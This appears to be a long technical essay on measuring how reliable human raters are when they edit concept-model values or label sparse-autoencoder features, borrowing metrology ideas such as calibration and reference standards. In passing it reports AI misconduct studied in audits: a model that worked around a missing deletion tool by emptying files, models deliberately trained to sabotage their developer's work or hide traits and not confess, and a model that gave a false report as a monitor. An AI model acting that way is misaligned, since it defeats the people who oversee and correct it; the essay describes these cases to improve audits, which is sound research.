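# Measuring how reliable people are when they correct or audit a model's internal concepts

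## Where human concept judgements enter, and the measurement ideas needed to test them

A concept judgement is a person's answer on whether a named concept is present in an input, such as a striped chest in a photograph of a bird, or whether that concept is what an internal part of a model responds to. Interpretability research, which tries to make the workings of neural networks understandable, depends on these judgements when people correct the concepts a model has predicted, name the features inside it, and use those names to decide what to remove from the model or whether the model is acceptable. Whoever makes the judgement is called a rater, usually a person but sometimes another model.

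Raters make mistakes, and those mistakes affect every result that depends on their answers. Yet most methods that use raters don't measure how often they are wrong. Metrology, the science of measurement, has procedures for deciding how far to trust an instrument, and many of these also work for a person who labels things "present" or "absent".

### Editing a concept value

A concept bottleneck model computes its output in two steps. A first network g takes the input x, say the pixels of an x-ray, and predicts a list of concepts, c = g(x), with one entry for each concept the designers chose in advance. A second function f computes the output from that list alone, y = f(c), which is why the list is called a bottleneck. Because each entry has a meaning, a human rater can overwrite it. An edit (the literature calls it an intervention) replaces one entry of c with the rater's value, leaves the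 other entries unchanged and runs f again. For example, if g gave "bone spur" a low score but the rater can see a bone spur, the rater raises that score, and y may change.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 36,369 knee x-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their model used ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, to grade arthritis on a four-level scale. Replacing two of the ten concept predictions with the recorded values cut the model's typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

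Some edits convert the rater's answer into a score instead of copying it directly. Koh and colleagues also built a model that names one of 200 bird species from 112 attributes, and in some versions f takes raw attribute scores instead of yes-or-no values. A "yes" from the rater then sets the attribute's score to the 95th percentile of the training scores, and a "no" sets it to the 5th, whether the rater is certain or hesitant.

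### Naming a feature

Most networks have no list of named concepts to edit. Their internal state at a given moment is a long list of numbers, an activation, and the single numbers in it (neurons) seldom correspond to anything a person can describe. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation a as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

a = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + b + e

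Each v is a fixed direction, or feature, and each s is how strongly that feature is active on the current input. The term b is a constant, and e is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both a large e and large strengths, so most of the strengths are zero on any one input. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used 64 times as many directions as the activation has numbers, and e still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

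Someone has to interpret each direction by looking at the inputs on which the feature is most active, judging what they have in common and writing a label, because this procedure doesn't assign meanings.

Anthropic relied on such labels when it assessed its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An automated procedure matched features to concepts that analysts had listed beforehand, such as deception and distress, and the analysts added other features they noticed along the way. In one training episode, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model planned this. Anthropic was concerned that training on the episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it represented internally as a moral one. That inference depends on the label being right. If the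 feature responds to apologies in general, or to any account of a failed task, its activation doesn't show that the model represented the restriction as moral.

### Removing features and passing models

Marks and colleagues used human labels of a model's features to decide which ones to remove. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but gave it only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced test set, it got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. The researchers then found 67 features that contributed to its accuracy. For each one, they looked at the texts on which it was most active and the words whose probability changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession and removed them. Accuracy on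 profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

As a comparison, Marks and colleagues used labelled data to identify the 55 features most responsible for the gender signal, then removed them. Accuracy on profession was again 88.5%, so the human judgements worked well as a batch. But no single feature had a known correct answer, so the experiment can't provide an error rate for individual judgements. Two or three of the 55 removals may have been mistakes that the rest outweighed.

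The decision can also be to leave a model as it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an example from September. A tool turned activations from an early snapshot of the model into sentences. A second model, a version of Claude, read those sentences beside transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, and looked for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, such as making something up while internally representing it as made up. People reviewed the groups and concluded that none of the patterns indicated a significant misalignment concern, meaning a serious conflict between the model's aims and its developer's. This was one part of a larger assessment, but its conclusion rests on people's readings of machine-written descriptions, and no step compares a reader's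 answer with a known one.

### The rater as oracle

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) points out that systems that accept edits typically treat the rater as an oracle. An oracle is always right and always sure, so its answer should always override the model's. The usual experiment makes the same assumption, because it involves no raters. The experimenter starts with a data set whose items already have concept labels and simulates an edit by replacing the model's prediction with the label. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes its test this way, as replacing predicted concepts with "ground-truth concepts at test time".

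That swap assumes that a real rater, looking at the item, would give the answer on the label, and that the label is correct. Koh and colleagues acknowledged the weakness of both assumptions. The "oracle" concept values for their knee x-rays came mostly from a single radiologist rather than a consensus of several. The bird labels were noisy, so they cleaned them by majority vote within each species: if more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings, even if a rater would say that its wings look brown in the photograph. They restricted edits to visible parts of the bird, but still called the results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that birds of one species always share their attributes.

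The point matters beyond one paper. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 use the same bird photographs. Its synthetic test suggests that assuming edits are always correct can hide how much mistakes reduce their benefit. Perfect edits raised a model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%, while edits by a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time raised it only to 86.0%.

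### What a shop scale teaches

Suppose a grocer puts a certified one-kilogram weight on the shop scale ten times. The readings range from 1,003 to 1,005 grams and average 1,004. Calibration means comparing the readings with the known weight and recording the result, in this case that the scale reads 4 grams high at one kilogram. It doesn't change the scale. Adjustment is the separate step of altering the scale so that it shows 1,000 grams. The scale then needs a new calibration, because the old record describes it before the adjustment. Instead of adjusting the scale, the grocer can subtract 4 grams from readings near one kilogram.

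The certified weight is the reference standard. Its certificate states a mass and its uncertainty, perhaps 1,000.00 grams give or take 0.05. A calibration laboratory got that figure by comparing the weight with a better one, which someone had compared with a national standard, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. The documented series of comparisons is the calibration chain, and metrologists say that a weight with one has traceability. Each comparison adds some uncertainty.

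Trueness is how close the average of many readings comes to the reference value; here it is 4 grams off. Precision is how close the readings lie to one another; here they are within a gram or so of their average. The grocer's scale therefore has good precision but poor trueness. Repeated weighing would not reveal the error without the reference weight, because the next ten readings would also average about 1,004 grams.

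Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains once the grocer has used everything known about the scale. A bag of apples might weigh 750 grams, give or take 2 grams to cover the scatter of the readings, the uncertainty stated on the certificate and perhaps a counter that is not quite level. The error is the difference between the result and the bag's true weight, which nobody knows. The uncertainty is an estimate of how large that error could reasonably be.

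### The same ideas applied to a rater

Suppose a hypothetical rater judges whether birds in photographs have a striped chest. Instead of certified weights, the test uses 200 reference items, which are photographs whose correct answers are known well enough to test someone on, each with a stated uncertainty. Half show a striped chest.

| | Rater answers "present" | Rater answers "absent" | Total |
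|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest present | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Striped chest absent | 6 | 94 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of present concepts that the rater calls present, 88/100 = 0.88. Specificity is the share of absent concepts that the rater calls absent, 94/100 = 0.94. Measuring these rates calibrates the rater but doesn't change how they judge, so they will still miss about 12 of every 100 striped chests. Adjustment would mean retraining the rater or rewriting the instructions, then testing again.

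The grocer can correct each reading on the scale by subtracting 4 grams, but a single answer of "absent" can't be corrected this way. If we know the error rates, we can correct a total over many photographs or estimate the probability that one answer is correct, but we can't tell which answers are wrong.

Metrologists have begun to define terms for this kind of case. *Nominal properties* (Nordin, 2021) presents draft entries for the international vocabulary of metrology on properties without magnitude, such as blood group. These make up about a tenth of the properties that medical laboratories determine. Whether determining a category counts as measurement is disputed, and the third edition of the vocabulary reserves the word for quantities. An earlier proposal that Nordin cites defines "examination trueness" as the fraction of answers that match the reference. For the invented rater, this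 is (88 + 94)/200 = 0.91.

That one number can mislead as a description of a rater because it depends on the mix of items. Suppose that in working use the invented rater meets a striped chest in only 10% of photographs, a share known as the prevalence. If the two error rates hold, the expected fraction of correct answers becomes 0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.94 = 0.934. The fraction rises only because more of the photographs lack a striped chest, and the rater judges those more accurately. Sensitivity and specificity do not automatically shift with the mix, which is why they are stated separately.

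For human raters, precision can mean repeatability or reproducibility. Repeatability is how well a rater agrees with their own earlier judgement when they see the same photograph again under the same conditions, and reproducibility is agreement between different raters, times or settings. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, since a rater may mistake the shadow of a twig for a stripe every time.

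The draft vocabulary describes uncertainty using "examination reliability", the probability that an answer matches the reference value. Nordin illustrates it with a hypothetical laboratory that assigns a virus sample to a variant with probability 0.995. The sources of uncertainty include the reference library, the preparation of the sample and the possibility of someone misreading the pattern. The probability also depends on which answers are permitted. A rater who may answer "chest not visible" is doing a different task from one who must choose between "present" and "absent", so the figures from one task do not apply to the other.

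Nordin gives two preconditions for comparing results, including categorical ones. The results must be traceable to a common reference material, and they must come with some statement of uncertainty or reliability. Two teams that each report how often a model mistakes plain chests for striped ones meet the first condition only if their raters' answers trace back to the same reference items, or to items that someone has compared with each other. For a bird, the chain might run from the working rater through the reference photographs to an ornithologist with the specimen in hand. It is much less clear what the final reference would be for a feature labelled "guilt and shame".

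### Two meanings of "calibration"

In machine learning, "calibration" usually means confidence calibration. A source of probabilities is well calibrated in this sense if the answers it gives with, say, 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibrating a rater is instead a procedure that yields the rater's error rates, and it doesn't require the rater to state any confidence.

A rater can have well-calibrated confidence without precisely known error rates, or the reverse. If the invented rater said he was 91% sure of each of the 200 answers, his confidence would be perfectly calibrated, since 182 of them, or 91%, are right. He would still miss 12 of every 100 striped chests, and his confidence would not show which answers to doubt. A rater whose sensitivity and specificity are known to two decimals can also be badly overconfident.

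The verb "calibrate" is also confusing. Skirzyński and colleagues "calibrate" the output probabilities of some of their models by changing them to fit a held-out part of the data, which a metrologist would call an adjustment.

Confidence calibration matters in practice once raters are allowed to express doubt. The people who labelled the bird photographs marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". To feed those marks into a model as probabilities, Collins and colleagues had to choose a number for each, and their choice affected how well the model performed. Measuring how often answers marked "probably" are right requires reference items.

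## Defining the concept so that an answer can be right or wrong

A reference item needs a correct answer, and a photograph doesn't have one until someone has fixed the question. The invented rater's sensitivity of 0.88 comes from 100 photographs in which a striped chest was "present", and that word can mean different things. Suppose one photograph shows a bird from behind, and birds of its species normally have striped chests. At least three reasonable questions apply to it:

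| Question | Unit judged | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do birds of this species usually have a striped chest? | The species | Yes |
| Does this bird have a striped chest? | The individual bird | Probably, but the photograph can't settle it |
| Does this photograph show a striped chest? | The photograph | No |

A rater who answers "absent" is wrong on the first question, claims more than the photograph can show on the second, and is right on the third. An error rate can't be interpreted until the tester has written down which question the rater is supposed to answer.

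Choosing the unit can be hard even when everyone can see the evidence. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed a researcher whose team had marked gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. People in court interrupt one another, so the team could mark an exchange three times, sentence by sentence, or once as a whole. They chose the larger unit because they expected raters to agree on it more often. This meant they could no longer count repetitions, although a remark heard five times may affect a listener more than one heard once. Any gain in agreement came from changing the question rather than from raters judging better.

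### How the CUB labels came about

Much of the work on concept bottleneck models uses CUB, a data set of 11,788 bird photographs that lists 312 attributes for each. According to Koh and colleagues, each annotation came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert. The worker could choose "guessing", "probably", "definitely" or "not visible". This scale combines how sure the worker was with whether the photograph shows the attribute. Attributes marked "not visible" still have a present-or-absent label in the data.

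After setting each species' attributes by majority vote, Koh and colleagues dropped every attribute that fewer than ten species had, which left the 112 that their model uses. Other researchers adopted the same procedure. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes that the procedure improves overall performance but can make a model less fair.

After the vote, each label describes the species rather than the individual photograph, although the data set still attaches it to a photograph. A photograph of a bird from behind therefore has the label "striped chest" if workers saw stripes in most of the other photographs of its species.

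Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the workers' original answers and found that they match on about 82% of image–concept pairs. The match rises only to about 84% for the answers that workers marked "definitely", which are about 55% of the pairs, so workers' hesitancy is not the main cause of the mismatches.

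The paper gives three causes. First, pose, obstacles or low resolution can hide part of a bird, so the species label can include a leg colour that nobody could see in the photograph. Second, the vote removes real differences within a species, such as those between the sexes. Third, workers make mistakes. One photograph shows only a bird's head, but the worker marked attributes of the body and tail. The 82% figure doesn't separate these causes, so it doesn't measure the error rate of either the workers or the species labels.

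### A correct rater with a poor score

Suppose that 20 of 100 photographs of striped-chested species show the bird from behind, hiding its chest (the numbers are invented). A tester who uses the species labels as the answer key expects "present" for all 100. A flawless rater who reports what each photograph shows will answer "present" for only 80. The tester will record a sensitivity of 0.80 and count 20 correct answers as mistakes.

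The invented rater's score falls too. On the 80 visible chests, the rater says "present" 0.88 × 80 = 70.4 times on average. If hidden chests mislead the rater as seldom as plain ones do, they add another 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. The recorded sensitivity is 71.6/100, or about 0.72, though the rater judges exactly as before. If v is the share of photographs in which the chest is visible, then

recorded sensitivity = v × sensitivity + (1 − v) × (1 − specificity).

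Specificity can also fall. If only the males of a species have stripes and most of the photographs show females, the vote marks stripes as absent from every photograph of that species. A rater's correct report of stripes on a male then counts as a false alarm.

Someone who recognised the species and answered from a field guide would match the labels on all 100 photographs without looking at a chest. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model can likewise reach 100% concept accuracy on these labels by identifying the species and looking up the answers for it, while a model that followed the evidence in each photograph would match only about 82% of them.

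Saralajew and colleagues also found signs that models learn something other than the named concept. When they restricted each concept score to a small patch of the image and trained on species labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts relied on the head. An entry called "striped chest" may therefore represent "belongs to a species with a striped chest", whereas a rater judges whether the chest in the image is striped. They did not test edits directly.

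Even when a data set records doubt, people who use it can discard that doubt later. CheXpert, a collection of chest x-rays, labels 14 observations as positive, negative or uncertain. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) recoded "uncertain" as "absent" to make the task yes-or-no. A rater who correctly detects a faint abnormality that was originally labeled "uncertain" would then be scored as wrong.

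### Doubt that a better rater can't remove

Some crowdworkers who labelled CUB called a species' belly red, while others called it rufous, a reddish brown. Looking more closely wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because nobody had defined where red ends and rufous begins.

Metrologists use the term "definitional uncertainty" for the part of a result's uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of what is being measured. The result's total uncertainty can't be smaller than this part. *Toward a harmonized treatment of nominal properties in metrology* (Mari, 2017) gives the example of a rod whose two ends aren't quite parallel, so its length has no single exact value, however good the ruler is.

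Changing the definition can change a rater's scores even when the rater's answers stay the same. Suppose that 5 of the 100 "present" photographs in the invented test show only faint streaks, and that a stricter definition would move them to "absent". If the rater called all five absent, sensitivity rises from 0.88 to 88/95 = 0.93 and specificity stays at 0.94 (99/105). If the rater called all five present, sensitivity falls to 83/95 = 0.87 and specificity to 94/105 = 0.90.

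Categories based on appearance have a further problem. A row of photographs could run from a plain chest to a boldly striped one in steps so small that nobody can tell neighbours apart. If photographs that look alike must get the same label, the whole row gets one label. Mari knows of no better general solution than to assume that two things which each match a third also match each other. A tester can't assume this about faint streaks and has to set a cutoff, such as three distinct dark streaks. Some photographs will still be borderline, and the tester can count them.

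### Five reasons for an answer that looks wrong

A mismatch between an answer and the key doesn't show which one is wrong. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and distinguished five sources of trouble. All the examples below except the last are invented.

| Source | What is wrong | Example | Remedy |
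|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater did not follow the instructions | A tired rater judges by the wings | Retrain the rater, give feedback or exclude the rater |
| Ambiguity | The instructions don't settle the answer | Nobody has said whether faint streaks count | Improve the instructions or revise the categories |
| Impossibility | The item doesn't settle the answer | The bird has its back to the camera | Process the item differently or remove it |
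| Subjectivity | The answer depends on the rater's values, beliefs or assumptions | Raters differ on whether an email is pushy | Improve the instructions or revise the categories |
| Annotator identity | The rater is not the kind of rater the task needs | A model answers a question about human preferences | Exclude the rater |

The remedies overlap, but confusing the sources of low agreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who often treated every case of low agreement as the workers' error, and who rejected the work of large numbers of them without pay. Retraining raters doesn't help when the photograph doesn't show the chest they are asked about.

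The paper recommends two ways to tell the sources apart. Offering raters an extra answer, "this item can't be annotated", separates impossible items from ambiguous instructions. To separate ambiguity from subjectivity, the tester can give the same rater the same items again later, since a rater with a settled opinion should give the same answers. The second method is less decisive because a rater who has settled on one reading of a vague instruction will also give the same answers. The study is qualitative and does not test whether matching the remedy to the source produces better labels.

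In CUB, hidden parts are a case of impossibility, and the red or rufous belly is a case of ambiguity. Voting by species made the labels uniform but addressed neither problem. It also created mismatches that fit none of the five sources, because they arose after the workers had answered.

How much a definition must specify also depends on the concept. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), participants could correct "striped chest" in a sparrow classifier. The researchers regard such visual concepts as more objective than cues in emails such as "time pressure", and they renamed some concepts to make them less ambiguous.

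### The strongest activations, or all of them

When raters judge the name of a feature inside a language model, it is easy to overlook the unit they are judging. For example, a rater reads the passages on which the feature is most active and decides whether the name "apology" fits. The rater's answer applies to those passages, but people then use the name for everything the feature responds to.

Suppose a feature is active at 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that the model processes as single units) in a body of test text. Of the 50 strongest activations, 47 fall within an apology. Of 500 activations chosen at random, only 210 do, and the rest fall within refusals, bad news and reports of failed tasks. If a name "fits" when it is right at least 90% of the time, "apology" fits the strongest activations (94%) but not the activations as a whole (42% in the random sample). A rater who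 approved the name after reading the top 50 passages would be right about those passages, but an answer key based on the random sample would mark the judgement as wrong.

The right question to ask about a feature's label depends on how the label will be used. Marks and colleagues judged each of the 55 features they removed from their classifier partly by the texts on which it was most active, but removing a feature also eliminated its weak activations. Anthropic's inference from the feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" rested on one training episode, so the label supports that inference only if it fits activations of about the strength seen in that episode.

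Whether the feature activates on every text that contains an apology is a separate question, because a name can fit all of a feature's activations even if the feature misses most apologies. An auditor who is reassured by an inactive "deception" feature needs to know how much deception it misses, and studying only the cases where it activates cannot show that.

These questions are easier to test if the rater judges individual passages instead of the feature as a whole. The rater reads a passage without knowing how active the feature was and answers whether the marked token belongs to an apology, which can be right or wrong. The tester then calculates how often the name fits and compares that rate with a threshold chosen in advance.

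The definition must also state how much surrounding text the rater sees, because that determines what counts as "visible" for a passage. "I should have told you" may be an apology or a threat, and a rater can't tell which from the sentence alone.

### Whether judging a category counts as measurement

Metrologists have long written definitions of this kind for quantities, but they have not settled whether category judgements belong to their field. The third edition of their vocabulary (VIM3) excludes such judgements in a note: "Measurement does not apply to nominal properties", meaning properties that have no magnitude.

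Nordin, Dybkaer and colleagues (2018), in *Vocabulary on nominal property, examination, and related concepts for clinical laboratory sciences*, accepted that exclusion and wrote a parallel set of terms. They call the process "examination". Its uncertainty is the fraction of answers that differ from a reference value (0.09 for the invented rater), and its traceability is a calibration chain like that of a weight. The scheme allows for human judgement, because an eye can be an essential part of the examining system and the reference can be someone's memory of a colour. But the uncertainty figure is only as good as the reference. If the reference is a species label, the correct answers about birds seen from behind are counted as uncertainty because they differ from it.

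The vocabulary also has a compact format for specifying what someone examines, which names the system, the component, the kind of property and the permitted values. The invented rater's task, with a third answer added, might look like this:

Photograph(bird)—Chest; pattern({striped, not striped, not visible})

The scheme fits raters less well in two respects. It excludes yes-or-no values that can be ranked by size, which may include "striped chest present" if that means "more than a certain amount of striping". It also uses "calibration" for training a person to answer, such as teaching them to identify birds from certified pictures and sounds, but this training leaves the person's error rates unknown.

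Other metrologists reject the separate term "examination". The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations, writes the vocabulary. Positions differ widely in the comments on an earlier draft of the fourth edition (JCGM, 2023). One comment is that chemists and biologists already have an established idea of qualitative measurement and don't need "examination". Another is that nominal properties don't directly belong to metrology, with a suggestion to delete the chapter on them. A third is a proposal to widen the definition of "quantity", which would bring categories under measurement.

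The working group replied that the scope of measurement was a strategic question, and it kept the separate chapter. It also rejected a claim that nominal properties are subjective. Some comments drew on research that treats people as measuring instruments, and the group deferred those comments to a fifth edition.

Mari, a member of the working group writing in his own name, argues for treating quantities and categories in a common way. He starts from three features usually ascribed to measurement: it is experimental, it gives information the public can trust, and that information is quantitative. Determining a category can have the first two features without the third. Whether we find that a rod is 0.123 metres long or that it is a cylinder, we compare it with a reference and report a value.

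For Mari, measuring a length differs from identifying a shape mainly in the reference. Every possible length can be expressed in metres, but someone has to list the possible shapes and provide a standard for each. The answer "cylinder" is more informative when the alternatives are "cone", "sphere", "cube" and "other" than when the only alternative is "other", so it is incomplete without the list. Mari then goes through the steps of a measurement, from defining the reference to obtaining the final result, and finds a counterpart for each in the recognition of printed characters. He leaves open whether to call the process measurement.

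A given concept may lack a usable reference, even though the parallel in structure is convincing. In Mari's example, a prototype or an algorithm defines the shape of each letter with no uncertainty. There is no such standard for an apology, so people would have to agree on one.

According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of 23 January 2026, the committee decided to send the final draft of the fourth edition to its member organisations for a six-month vote. The draft covers nominal properties at greater length than VIM3. It takes most of its entries on them from the 2018 vocabulary and keeps that vocabulary's definition of examination uncertainty. If the members accept the draft, only editorial comments can lead to changes before publication, and technical objections must wait for a later edition.

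Two of the members, the standards bodies ISO and IEC, scheduled their own ballot from 21 April to 14 July 2026. They listed the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), as not published. The committee next meets on 22 January 2027. VIM3 and its exclusion remain in force until the new edition appears.

The vote makes little practical difference to someone testing a rater. Under either name, the tester has to state the property, list the permitted answers and provide a reference for each.

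### A checklist for a written definition

Written definitions are often missing. Harvey and colleagues cite a review of text collections annotated for negation. A third of the collections had no annotation guidelines, and the rest had incomplete or inconsistent ones. The checklist below covers the choices that determine whether an answer is right. Both filled-in examples are invented, including their trial results. The bird example permits a third answer, so a tester would have to measure the invented rater's error rates again before using that example.

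| To be settled | Visual concept: "striped chest" | Language-model feature: "apology" |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the answer | Correcting an entry in a bird classifier | Deciding whether an auditor may rely on the feature's name |
| Question for the rater | Does this photograph show a striped chest? | Does the marked token belong to an apology? |
| Unit judged | One photograph; if it shows several birds, the largest | One token, drawn at random from all tokens at which the feature is active |
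| What counts | At least three distinct dark streaks on the chest | A speaker or writer accepts fault and expresses regret |
| What does not count | Spots, shadows, or streaks on the sides only | Condolences, or regret about something that was nobody's fault |
| Evidence the rater may use | The photograph at full size, without the species name | The 100 tokens before and after, without the feature's strength |
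| Permitted answers | Present, absent, not visible | Present, absent, not enough context |
| When to give the third answer | Less than half of the chest is in view, even if the rater knows the species | Both readings remain possible after reading the whole passage |
| What happens to that answer | The model's value stays as it is; nobody recodes the answer as "absent" | The tester reports its share separately; nobody recodes it as "absent" |
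| Who may judge | People who have passed a test on reference photographs | Fluent readers of the language who have passed a test on reference passages |
| Source of the correct answer | Two ornithologists who judge the same photograph separately, and a third if they differ | Three trained readers who judge separately and then discuss their differences |
| Doubt left by the definition | The ornithologists could not settle 3 of 100 trial photographs | The readers could not settle 9 of 100 trial passages |
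| Rule for an overall verdict | None; each photograph stands alone | The name fits if at least 90% of the tokens with enough context are "present" |

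## Building reference items with known answers

Even with a written definition of what makes an answer right, someone has to establish the right answer for each photograph or passage in the test, and how much doubt remains about it. The invented rater's 0.88 and 0.94 can't be more trustworthy than those answers.

Organisers of laboratory proficiency tests also need reference items with known answers. They send samples of one material to many laboratories and compare each result with an assigned value, which they treat as correct. ISO (2015), a standard on the statistics of these tests, lists several sources for this value: a sample mixed to a known recipe, a certified reference material, one laboratory's result, or a consensus of either expert laboratories or the participants. It describes advantages of values that do not depend on the participants' results. The current edition, ISO (2022),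 also covers expert opinion, for example when people sort items into known categories by inspection.

For concept judgements, the sources come down to four:

| Source of the answer | Example | What it can certify | What it can't certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | A program draws a bird with stripes | That the maker put the concept there | That a viewer can see it, or that it looks as it does in real photographs |
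| A better measurement | An ornithologist examines the bird itself | Whether the bird has stripes | Whether the photograph shows them |
| Expert adjudication | Two ornithologists judge the photograph, and a third decides if they differ | The best available reading of the photograph | Anything that experts with the same training all misread |
| Consensus | Ten raters vote | That the raters answer alike | That they are right |

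Measuring a bird more accurately can make the answer key worse if the photograph doesn't show the measured feature, for example because it was taken from behind. Testers can avoid this problem by making pictures whose contents they control. A program that assembles pictures from a list of parts can record the right answers as it draws, and one benchmark for concept bottleneck models consists of robots drawn this way. Testers can also paint stripes onto photographs of plain-chested birds to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single concept. Someone still has to inspect a sample, because a wing may cover the stripes or they may be too faint to meet the definition.

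### Models with a planted trait

An auditor's verdict on a whole model is hard to check because nobody can look up whether an ordinary model has a hidden aim. To create cases with known answers, researchers train a trait into some models but not others, then give them all to an auditor who doesn't know which ones have it.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a human auditor at Anthropic this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of the company's internal code and instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work. They collected its responses, deleted the instruction and the private reasoning, and trained the model on what remained. This produced three models that sabotaged the work without being instructed to. One had also been trained on invented documents that described the sabotage and gave a motive for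 it. Two models without sabotage training served as the "absent" items.

An automated agent then generated about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. The auditor, Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to classify the five models. He got all of them right, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others. Only one saboteur stood out in the agent's summaries and average scores. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two, but its summaries of thousands of conversations omitted that evidence.

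Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, since coin tosses would have a 1 in 32 chance of classifying all five correctly. The "absent" items were also less certain than they look, because both models misbehaved more than the company's released models, and one gave a false report while acting as a monitor. A training record can show that nobody planted sabotage in a model, but not that the model has no tendency to sabotage.

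The record also does not prove that a planted trait took hold. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 models, built from 14 traits, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Every model showed its trait more strongly than the untrained original. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) set a stricter test, with criteria written down in advance, for 13 of the traits in smaller versions of the models. The trait had to appear in more than half of the responses to prompts chosen to trigger it, and the 95% confidence interval for its increase over the untrained model had to lie wholly above 20 percentage points.

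Seven of the 13 models passed. Those that failed included one trained to flatter and one trained to be secretly loyal to Russian geopolitical interests. An auditor who found no secret loyalty in the latter would have contradicted the training record but might still have described the model correctly.

A planted trait doesn't provide an answer key for features either. The researchers know that the model sabotages, but not which of its internal directions represents sabotage, or whether any single direction does. Testing a feature's name therefore still requires passages with known answers.

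### What ISO 33406 asks of a reference material

Laboratories that identify plants or DNA need reference materials too, such as a powder from a certified species. ISO's *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024), known as ISO 33406, offers guidance to the people who make them. ISO wrote it for physical materials, so applying it to images, texts and features is an analogy:

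| Property | What the maker of a material should do | For a set of images or texts | For a feature's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned value | State the category and the criteria for assigning it | Give one answer per item, with the definition behind it | State whether the name fits, with the threshold for "fits" |
| Homogeneity | Check that all units of a batch have the same value | If one label covers many items, check a random sample of them | Check activations of all strengths |
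| Stability | Check that transport and storage leave the value unchanged, and give a period of validity | Check that resizing leaves the streaks visible; review the answers when the definition changes | Let the result expire when someone retrains the model or the autoencoder |
| Statement of doubt | Tell users enough to judge whether the confidence meets their needs | Give a probability, or a grade on an explained scale | Give a range for the share of activations that the name fits |
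| Documented origin | Keep an unbroken record from source to final package | Record the source, every alteration and who labelled the item | Record the versions of the model and autoencoder, and the text sampled |

Homogeneity matters most where one answer covers many items. According to an overview article with the same title (2024), a maker who assigns the value to each unit separately doesn't need to compare the units. The same applies to a tester who checks every photograph individually. But in CUB, one vote covers all the photographs of a species, and a feature's name covers thousands of activations. Both cases call for a fairly large random sample. If a tester checks 60 random items and finds no wrong label, up to about 5% of the labels could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

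ISO's final draft of the standard (2023) accepts origin as evidence of what a material is, but recommends additional evidence to confirm it. For example, the source and appearance of a seed from a botanical institute may not be enough to establish its species. Similarly, a training record documents the origin of a planted trait, and a behaviour test like that of Kane and colleagues confirms the trait. The draft also allows expert judgement. Botanists identify plants by comparing them with voucher specimens, which are preserved plants kept for reference, and a tester could give experts a fixed set of example photographs for the same purpose.

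The standard uses "confidence" to describe doubt about a category, because "measurement uncertainty" applies only to quantities. A maker may express confidence as a probability, as a sensitivity and specificity, or in words such as "very confident" if the scale is explained. Numbers are optional, but a tester needs them to correct a rater's scores for errors in the key.

Unlike Nordin and colleagues, ISO considers traceability inapplicable to categories, because the official definition requires a chain of calibrations. For categories, ISO instead describes a "documented unbroken chain of qualitative comparisons".

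### Consensus when no reference value exists

When a quantity has no reference value, metrologists can use an average of several laboratories' results instead, but they can't average categories such as "crack" and "cavity". The *IUPAC/CITAC guide* (Kuselman, Gadrich and colleagues, 2025), written for two international chemistry bodies, therefore treats consensus as homogeneity, meaning that the probability of each answer should be the same at every laboratory.

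Their method splits the variation in the answers into parts and tests whether the part due to the laboratories is larger than chance would produce. For K categories with shares p₁ to p_K, the total variation is

V = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σpₖ²).

With two categories this becomes V = 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they split evenly. If I raters each give the same number of answers, and rater i says "present" with frequency pᵢ, the part due to the raters is

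B = (4/I) × Σ(pᵢ − p)².

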